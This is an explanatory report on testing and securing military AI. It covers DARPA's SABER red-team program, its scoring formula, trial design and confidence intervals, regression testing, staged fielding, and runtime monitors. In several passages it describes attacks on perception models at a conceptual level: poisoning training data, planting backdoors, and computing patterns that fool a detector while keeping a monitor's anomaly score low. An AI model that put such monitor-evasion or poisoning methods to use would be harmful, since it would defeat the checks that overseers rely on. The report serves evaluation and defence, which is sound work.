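Contractors survey existing attack methods, select the promising ones and develop new ones. Each bidder had to describe how a team would deliver its method in the field and justify the expected damage, cost and time. Another contractor combines the methods into a toolkit. When designing a printed patch, for example, the toolkit has to account for the colours the printer can produce and how the patch will look from a moving vehicle. A government team then carries out the attacks on systems supplied by existing Pentagon projects.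 Bastian's long-term goal is a software agent that takes a description of the target and recommends attack methods.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which provides a baseline. The team gets general information about the target, but no passwords, ready-made backdoors or parameters before the attack. DARPA also told bidders that it would try four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker cannot even query the model. DARPA did not explain how white-box attacks fit with the rule against handing over parameters, though perhaps the team has to steal them first.

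During a run, the red team does not exchange information with the blue team, which operates the target system. The red team learns from the results afterwards. DARPA will also test how much it matters whether the blue team can notice an attack.

The red team may poison the data used to retrain a model, but DARPA does not guarantee that the blue team will train on it. This is realistic, since an enemy can't force an army to use its pictures. However, testing only the complete attack can hide a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of entering the data store, the poisoned pictures have a 50 per cent chance of surviving data cleaning, and the resulting backdoor works 60 per cent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and there is a 39 per cent chance that ten attempts all fail. Testers should therefore also run some tests in which they put the poison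 into the training data themselves, to see what it does.

### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

1 / (*a* · *P* + *b* · *T* + *c* · *C*).

*P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add to 1. Performance means average speed for the ground vehicle and the share of missions completed for the drone. DARPA wants the score to be 10 per cent above the baseline in the third month of each exercise, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth.

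The score is higher for cheap, quick attacks, which is sensible because an enemy will prefer them too. But it can rise without more damage. Let *a* be 0.5 and the other weights 0.25, and suppose the first attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 16, with *T* and *C* both at 0.6. Then *P* is 0.8 and the score is 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. The team can reach the final target of 2.0 either by slowing the vehicle to 8 km/h or by reducing *T* and *C* to 0.2 each while the vehicle still drives at 16 km/h. Anyone using the results to judge the vehicle therefore needs to see *P* separately.

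Average speed is also an incomplete measure of harm. A vehicle that no longer detects rocks may keep up its speed until it hits one, so testers should count collisions as well.

The team's score may also rise through practice alone, because by the ninth month the team will have attacked the same vehicle in three earlier experiments. DARPA could separate the effect of practice from that of the new tools by giving a second team the same practice but only the old tools.

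### Contracts and results

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, prepare for four months, run the two exercises one after the other and finish after two years. But BAE Systems did not receive its $3.9 million contract until 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA announced a $4.7 million contract with Lockheed Martin the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

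If the two years began with BAE's contract, three of the four ground experiments should have happened by the end of November 2026, and the last drone experiment would take place in November 2027. As of early December 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have announced the actual dates or published any results. The lack of published results doesn't show how the attacks went, because SABER is a SECRET programme and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

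Some of the systems may reach troops before the red team's results do. DARPA says on its web page that the Pentagon could deploy them within one to three years. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle was RACER, DARPA's off-road driving project, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer. If the bidder was right, DARPA declared the software ready to move to military units before the red team was due to attack it. DARPA made that announcement on 14 January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Bastian had told SIGNAL Media that thorough red-teaming should come before full-scale deployment of such vehicles.

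### Designing a trial

SABER measures weaknesses in its target systems, but DARPA put improvements to those systems outside the program's scope, though the red team will share its findings with the blue team. An army that wants to know whether its detector is ready for troops needs a trial that includes the repairs.

The testers begin by writing down what the attacker knows, what it can reach, and how much time and money it has. For a drone's detector, they might assume an enemy army that has captured one drone, has three months and $50,000, and can cover its own vehicles but can't enter the network. Without such limits, a successful attack may mean only that the testers had more help than any enemy would get. Testing several levels of access also helps show which secrets matter. If an attack works with the model's parameters and fails without them, the drone's owner has a strong reason to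 protect the model file.

Before anyone sees a result, the testers also choose one main measure of mission success, such as the share of vehicles the crew reports within two minutes. If they compared ten unrelated measures afterwards, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a false effect, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false effect. They should still record false alarms, since an attack that doubles the crew's workload with them could do as much harm as one that hides vehicles.

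They then run trials with and without the attack, keeping the routes, vehicles, crews and times of day the same and changing only the netting. They randomize the order because crews improve with practice. Without the unattacked runs, testers may mistake an ordinary failure for a successful attack. States could make the same mistake in a crisis and misjudge each other's intentions, according to RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office.

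Some runs should use netting without the computed pattern, since a random roof pattern produced most of the computed pattern's effect in the tests on aerial pictures. For data poisoning, testers have to compare models instead of flights. They need to train several models on clean data and several on poisoned data, because even two models trained on identical data can differ.

The red team should practise its attack on separate runs and adapt it after each one, including to any filter the army adds. Once the attack is final, the testers should measure it on fresh runs, because the best practice score would probably be partly due to luck.

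After the engineers repair the detector, the trial starts again. The red team needs time both to repeat the old attack and to look for a way around the repair. Testers should repeat the ordinary runs too, in case the repair damaged something else, and withhold some attack examples from the engineers.

### Reading the result

Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 vehicles without the attack and 60 of 100 with it, a drop of 30 percentage points. If all 200 sightings are independent, the standard error of the drop is

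√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.057.

A 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 19 to 41 points. The attack almost certainly works, but the army can't tell whether the attack would hide an extra fifth of the vehicles or two-fifths.

If the testers observed the same 100 vehicles under both conditions, they should use the number of vehicles whose result changed. With *b* vehicles found only without the attack and *c* found only with it, the standard error is

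√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / 100) / 100.

The same totals of 90 and 60 can then give different intervals.

| Found only without the attack | Found only with the attack | Drop in detection (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 21 to 39 points |
| 35 | 5 | 19 to 41 points |
| 40 | 10 | 17 to 43 points |

Matching narrows the interval only if vehicles that are easy to find without the attack also tend to be easy to find with it. Testers should therefore publish the number of changed results along with the totals.

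The number of flights can matter much more. Suppose the testers flew ten times in each condition and showed the drone ten vehicles on each flight, and the correlation between errors within a flight is 0.5. The correction used earlier for video frames then multiplies the variance by 5.5, and the interval for unmatched vehicles widens to roughly 4 to 56 points. Showing the drone more vehicles on the same flights would hardly narrow the interval, so the testers would need more flights.

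Even a narrow confidence interval describes only one attack, by one team, in the conditions of the trial. The result is a rough minimum for what an equally capable enemy could achieve. If this pattern lowers detection by 30 percentage points, an enemy with more money or a stolen copy of the model might find one that hides every vehicle. The trial also doesn't show how many vehicles an enemy would cover with the pattern, or whether it would work in snow.

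### What limits a red team

A red team can prove that a system has a fault but not that it has none. Suppose the team tries 20 different attacks and all fail. If these were a random sample of the attacks an enemy might try, testers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 14 per cent of such attacks work. But the enemy needs only one that works, and the team's attacks are not a random sample, because the team tries only what its members think of. A team of machine-learning specialists, for example, might never have thought of the Marines' cardboard box.

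SABER's eight experiments include about eight weeks of attacks over two years. Everyone who attends needs at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA expects a dispersed team to be impractical because the work is on site. University researchers can take part, but their universities must keep non-citizens away from the classified work. DARPA intends to pass SABER's methods to other organisations, including US Cyber Command and DOT&E. However, DOT&E has lost most of its posts, and its cyber red teams already need more resources.

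Classifying a red team's findings keeps them from the enemy but can also keep them from people who need them. If a red team finds a fault in a base model that ten contractors use, nine of those contractors may never hear about it unless the Pentagon has a secure way to warn them.

DARPA wants attacks that work against a variety of systems, and bidders could also propose ways to attack enemy drones. Anyone who stole these tools could use them against American equipment. In April 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and companies around the world, although Microsoft had released a fix in March. Similarly, an enemy could keep using a leaked camouflage pattern until engineers had retrained every model it fooled.

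### What software can take over

Software can do much of the search for attacks. It can try thousands of patterns, positions and lighting conditions in simulation, and repeat every known attack on each new version of a model. Testers can then reserve test flights for the few attacks that look most dangerous.

AI agents can also look for ordinary faults. In January 2026 the AI company Seekr (2026) announced an Army contract for agents that will search aviation and missile systems for weaknesses and generate ways to exploit them. Seekr claims this will take less time and money than manual analysis, but its announcement contains no results.

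Such agents also need protection. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries more to attack. The official meant agents that defend networks, but an agent that stores a list of a missile system's weaknesses would be an even more attractive target.

Simulated attacks cannot replace field trials, because a simulator reproduces only the conditions its designers included. In the lidar experiment described earlier, the attack that was more effective in simulation was less effective on an actual vehicle. People also have to decide what an enemy is likely to know and what counts as damage to the mission. For example, a program rewarded for slowing a vehicle may discard an attack that sends the vehicle at full speed into a friendly convoy.

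## How could testing keep pace with frequent updates and rapid fielding?

Testing could keep pace if testers repeated cheap tests on every update, saved expensive trials for the changes most likely to do harm, and kept checking each system after troops received it. Commercial software companies already work largely this way. The Pentagon has ordered or requested most of these methods but has put few of them fully into practice.

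In December 2025 the GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with those of leading companies, which test a basic version early, ask users about it and improve it in repeated cycles. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of this approach. Its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. The GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help plan programmes from the start, so that testing no longer gets only the time left over at the end. The Pentagon accepted seven, accepted five in part and rejected one. In a November memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered a more adaptable approach to testing, but he also called for less oversight of it.

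### Repeating tests on every update

A regression test runs a new version of a program on the same cases as the old version to check whether the update broke anything. Once someone has written the test, a computer can repeat it in minutes, so testers don't have to start over with each version.

Testers have to break down the results by type of target, because an average can hide a serious drop in performance on one type. For example, a detector might find 90 per cent of the 2,700 trucks and 90 per cent of the 300 launchers in a stored test set. If retraining raises its success rate to 92 per cent for trucks but lowers it to 75 per cent for launchers, its average improves because it finds 2,709 vehicles instead of 2,700, but it misses 45 more launchers.

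Looking at many groups separately will produce some false alarms, so testers should recheck suspicious results on new pictures. They also need new pictures to keep the test independent of the developers. Labelling 3,000 pictures at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, jointly asked companies for an "evaluation harness" that could test any supplier's AI (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, 2026). The harness would take in new models automatically, run them through set tasks and score the answers, even on classified networks with no outside connection. It would also simulate poor communications and carry out automated attacks, including malicious prompts. It could therefore test the language models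 that the Pentagon's manual on testing AI leaves out.

The unit also asked for tests that suppliers would find hard to game. According to Peck, a defence journalist, it wanted clear results for decision makers, including a definition of a good score. Defining a good score may take longer than building the software, and a harness can test a model on its release day only if someone has already decided what the model must be able to do. The unit does not appear to have announced a winner.

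The harness would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. The most recent public figures for Maven cover only the first two. Kane and Chaudhry report that in tests at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Analysts using Maven might beat both figures if they catch its errors, or fall below 84 per cent if they defer to it. Kane and Chaudhry also criticise the Pentagon for relying on suppliers' own benchmarks, which a government harness could replace.

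The Pentagon's AI office already has some of the necessary guidance and tools. Its test frameworks divide testing into tests of the model, the complete system, the people using it and its performance in operations. The office also publishes free software for testing image models. But the frameworks are only guidance, so a programme rushing to field a system can ignore them.

### Deeper tests where errors do more harm

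Testers could also spend less time on systems that can do little damage. For example, a team with 600 working weeks a year and 300 projects to test could give every project two weeks. Or it could spend 12 weeks on each of the 30 most dangerous projects and just under a week on each of the others.

Congress adopted this approach in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence act. The Pentagon's AI chief must lead a team that develops a standard way to assess models, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of each use. The Pentagon may accept other agencies' assessments to avoid duplicate work.

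The law required the Pentagon to set up the team by June 2026, finish the framework by June 2027 and assess all major AI systems by January 2028. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the team did not yet exist. Even if the Pentagon finishes the framework on time, a company that releases a model every three months will have released five or six since the law passed.

To count as major under the law, a system must also have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Maven easily qualifies, but a recognition model on a new attack drone with 200 pilots does not, even though its errors can kill people. The drone would still need the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires.

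*Safe and Effective* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Pentagon identify systems that need extra attention by looking for characteristics that make them hard to test or maintain, instead of relying on a broad definition of AI or on what suppliers report about themselves. This approach would flag a small drone model that engineers retrain every month, even if few people used it.

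Sorting systems by risk can go wrong when people find new uses for them. A language model might get a light test because clerks use it to summarise regulations, and then a targeting cell might start giving it intercepted messages. Approval therefore has to cover a particular use, and the software should block other uses where it can. Someone outside the project should set the risk level, since a project manager with a deadline has a reason to choose a low one.

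### Widening use in stages

In staged fielding, troops receive a system early but may use it only within limits, which commanders relax as evidence accumulates. These limits could cover where a drone flies, what it may attack and how much it does without its pilot. Troops get some benefit immediately, and testers can learn from real use.

Fielding an update to a small group of drones first also reduces the damage from a hidden fault. If a fault causes a wrong lock-on in 1 flight in 100, and 20 drones each fly once a day, the crews have about a 75 per cent chance of encountering it within a week, and can expect one or two wrong lock-ons by then. With 2,000 drones, they can expect 20 wrong lock-ons on the first day.

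The US similarly limits production of major hardware programmes before operational testing. For AI-enabled weapons, public examples with written conditions for each stage are hard to find. Ukrainian pilots usually mark the target themselves, which limits autonomy in practice but doesn't establish what evidence would justify removing the pilot.

The security approval that lets software onto a military network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a supplier may have replaced the model several times. Kane and Chaudhry recommend giving fast-changing models provisional security approval and continuing to monitor them. But they insist on a separate test of whether the model does its job, because a program can be harmless to the network and still misidentify targets.

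Staging also has drawbacks. Commanders have to track which units may do what, and most troops wait longer for the full system. An enemy can also get around the limits. For example, a drone that accepts false navigation signals may calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is actually over a village. It should therefore not attack if its camera and its satellite receiver give different locations.

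### Monitoring and withdrawal

A monitor is software that checks a model while troops use it. One common design looks for unfamiliar pictures. A neural network turns each picture into a list of internal numbers, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. If *mⱼ* is the average of number *j* over the training pictures and *sⱼ* its standard deviation, the monitor can compute

*D* = sum over *j* of ((*zⱼ* − *mⱼ*) / *sⱼ*)²

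and raise an alarm when *D* is too large.

Such alarms are unreliable for single pictures. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, warns that models cannot robustly detect data unlike their training data. Suppose the alarm sounds for 20 per cent of striped trucks and 5 per cent of ordinary vehicles. If 1 vehicle in 100 has stripes, only about 1 alarm in 26 will be for a striped truck, and crews will soon ignore them all.

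The same monitor can be useful when someone adds up its alarms. If the enemy paints every truck, alarms per 100 independent sightings rise from about 5 to about 20, far more than chance would explain. Headquarters could notice this within days and order new training pictures. The totals can also reveal slower changes that the National Academies mention, such as dirt building up on a sensor.

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can try to fool it too, by computing a pattern that misleads the detector while keeping *D* low. Attackers have adapted to other published defences in the same way. The best available defence is to add checks that don't depend on the same picture, such as a thermal camera or a person who reviews a random sample of sightings. A pattern then has to fool all of them, which makes an attack harder but not necessarily impossible.

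Backdoors are harder to test for because they may appear only once, when the enemy shows the trigger. Since testers can't try every trigger, the National Academies would rely first on keeping intruders away from the data, and then on monitors that detect drops in performance. They want testers to make a model fail with a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor reacts. Such a test shows that the monitor detects that failure, but it could still miss a subtler one.

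Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. Every drone should carry the last approved version of its model, and a named officer should be able to order crews to switch back to it. Testers can time the switch in a drill, including how long the order takes to reach units with poor communications. A drone already on its way without a link can't receive the order. If the old version has the same weakness, crews will have to fly by hand, so they need to keep practising.

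Monitoring needs storage, communications and staff, and the GAO's survey of ten AI projects suggests that some have not planned for it. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, KJZZ reports. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a security policy for all military AI by mid-June 2026, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It also requires a report by 31 August on gaps in existing defences. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. The report goes to congressional committees, and the law does not require its publication.

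### Contracts and access

None of these tests works well if the supplier withholds the model. CNAS wants contracts to require suppliers to explain how they designed a system and which parts use AI, so that testers don't encounter what it calls "hidden AI". Testers also need the model's parameters for white-box attacks, notice of every change, and the right to use data from the Pentagon's own operations. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often lacks that right because its contracts didn't secure it. In a separate GAO review, officials at the Pentagon and four other agencies named data rights and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties in buying AI.

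Suppliers will probably charge more for access to a model's parameters, and some may refuse it, because the parameters are their most valuable property. Testers could instead examine the model on the supplier's premises, or on a sealed government computer that keeps no copy. Wider access also gives spies more places to steal the model from, so the Pentagon should limit access to people who need it for a test.

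Congress has started using defense contracts to make AI more secure. The law firm Crowell & Moring says Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires a security framework for AI suppliers, which the Pentagon must then write into its purchasing rules and contractor certification scheme. The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits, according to a summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

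Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a Senate bill from October 2026 would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to disclose who can access their models' parameters and how their models have evaded safeguards. The companies would have to report security incidents such as theft within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities within seven days of finding that they are material. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information is still correct.

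The bill would help most with big language models. A small company that makes a drone's guidance module would usually fall below the $100 million threshold. If a supplier updates its model monthly, up to three versions could appear between confirmations, so testers would still need notice of each change.

### Shared ranges, data and staff

Shared tools and environments could relieve the shortage of test facilities and experts. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common simulation tools, including models of enemy threats, so that each programme doesn't build its own. Collins describes an early attempt, MEAT, in which a company is building prototypes of a reusable simulation environment with support from DOT&E, DARPA and several Navy offices. In section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress also ordered a task force to set up AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments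 for experiments and training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the sandbox had also missed its deadline.

An error in a shared simulator can affect every system tested on it. If the simulator makes snow look too smooth, for example, every detector that passes its winter test may fail in real snow. Programmes should therefore compare simulator results with those from real flights and tell other users about any differences.

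CNAS also suggests adapting range safety rules to uncrewed systems, which could make test flights quicker to arrange. That seems reasonable for a small drone over an empty range, but it is riskier when people work nearby, like the captain of the Navy support boat that capsized.

Staff are harder to share because there are so few. Officials told the GAO that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division is unlikely to fill its seven vacant posts during a restructuring, according to Military Times. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent test centres at places that already do classified evaluations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres would be less exposed to pressure from Pentagon leaders, though they would still depend on the Pentagon for data. Section 1507 of the act already protects some testers by barring the defense secretary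 from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a formal certification.

### A drone with monthly updates

Suppose an army has a drone that locks on to a vehicle after the pilot marks it, and engineers retrain the drone's recognition model every month. The following hypothetical plan shows how the proposals could fit together.

Testers first check the digital signature on the new model file and load the compressed version that will run on the drone. They run it on the stored pictures, including an independent set the engineers have never seen, and compare the results for each vehicle type with the old version's. They then retest every camouflage pattern and adversarial patch that has ever worked against the model. Finally, they replay recorded flights on the drone's own computer and feed the monitor a deliberate failure. All this could take a day or two, and the next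 steps depend on what the update changed.

| Change | Live trial? |
|---|---|
| More pictures of known vehicles | No, unless a stored test shows a drop |
| A new type of target | Yes, with that target and similar civilian vehicles |
| New camera or camera software | Yes, a short trial in several kinds of light |
| New network design or base model | Yes, with a fresh red-team attack |
| Less time for the pilot to cancel | Yes, with ordinary crews under jamming |

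An update that needs no live trial still goes first to a few drones, where it runs silently beside the old version. The old version steers, and the drone records what the new one would have done. This makes it possible to reuse earlier evidence, because

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version failed) + P(new fails where old succeeds).

The second term can only involve sightings where the two versions disagree, so people need to check only those.

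Suppose the army began with a full trial of 459 practice lock-ons without an error. It can then be 99 per cent confident that the original version fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Each monthly update then goes through 919 silent comparisons without a new error, which shows with the same confidence that it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. After four updates, the army can be at least 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. If 3 per cent is the most it will accept, the fifth update needs a new full trial, even though no single update looked dangerous.

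The calculation assumes that the sightings are independent and resemble those in later use. Enemy camouflage could fool both versions without making them disagree, so people should also check a random sample of sightings where the versions agree.

At first, the army might let the drone lock on only to armoured vehicles far from villages, and only while the pilot has a working link. Before allowing attacks on trucks, it could require a full trial with trucks and civilian lorries, a red-team attack and a successful withdrawal drill. It could set a stricter limit on errors before allowing attacks where jamming may stop the pilot from cancelling them. If errors rose above the limit at any stage, the drone would return to the previous stage until engineers found the cause.

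### What combat data leave out

Combat flights can supply far more data than a test range, but the surviving recordings are a biased sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flights fail because of the model. The army receives video from 90 per cent of the successful flights but only 20 per cent of the failures, because many of those drones crash out of range. It then has recordings of 810 successes and 20 failures, so the failure rate in its recordings is 2.4 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent.

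Testers can limit this error by counting every launch. In the example, 170 flights left no video. The failure rate was 2 per cent if all of them succeeded and 19 per cent if all of them failed. Reporting this wide range would keep readers from treating 2.4 per cent as a measurement. The range would narrow if drones sent back a few pictures during their approach, before they reached the worst jamming.

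If engineers retrain a detector only on trucks it has already found, they never train it on the ones it missed. Another sensor, or analysts searching randomly chosen stretches of road, can find some of those. These checks take analysts away from urgent work, so commanders are likely to cut them first when fighting intensifies.

### Limits in a crisis

Commanders may also drop the limits on a new system when a war starts, and they may be right to do so if the alternative is losing a position. Directive 3000.09 allows waivers in urgent cases, and the Israeli army reportedly approved wide use of Lavender after a short wartime check.

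Some limits can be built into the software so that removing one takes a deliberate act by a senior officer. That helps prevent removal through haste or carelessness, but it doesn't stop a senior officer who wants to remove the limit. Congress can demand explanations afterwards. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act gives Congress more insight into the use of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

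A more practical safeguard is to decide before a war which limits commanders may lift first, and for how long. An army might allow its drones to attack trucks after fewer trials but keep the ban on attacks near villages. If each exception ended after two weeks unless someone renewed it, and the monitors kept running, the officer deciding on a renewal would have two weeks of results to review.
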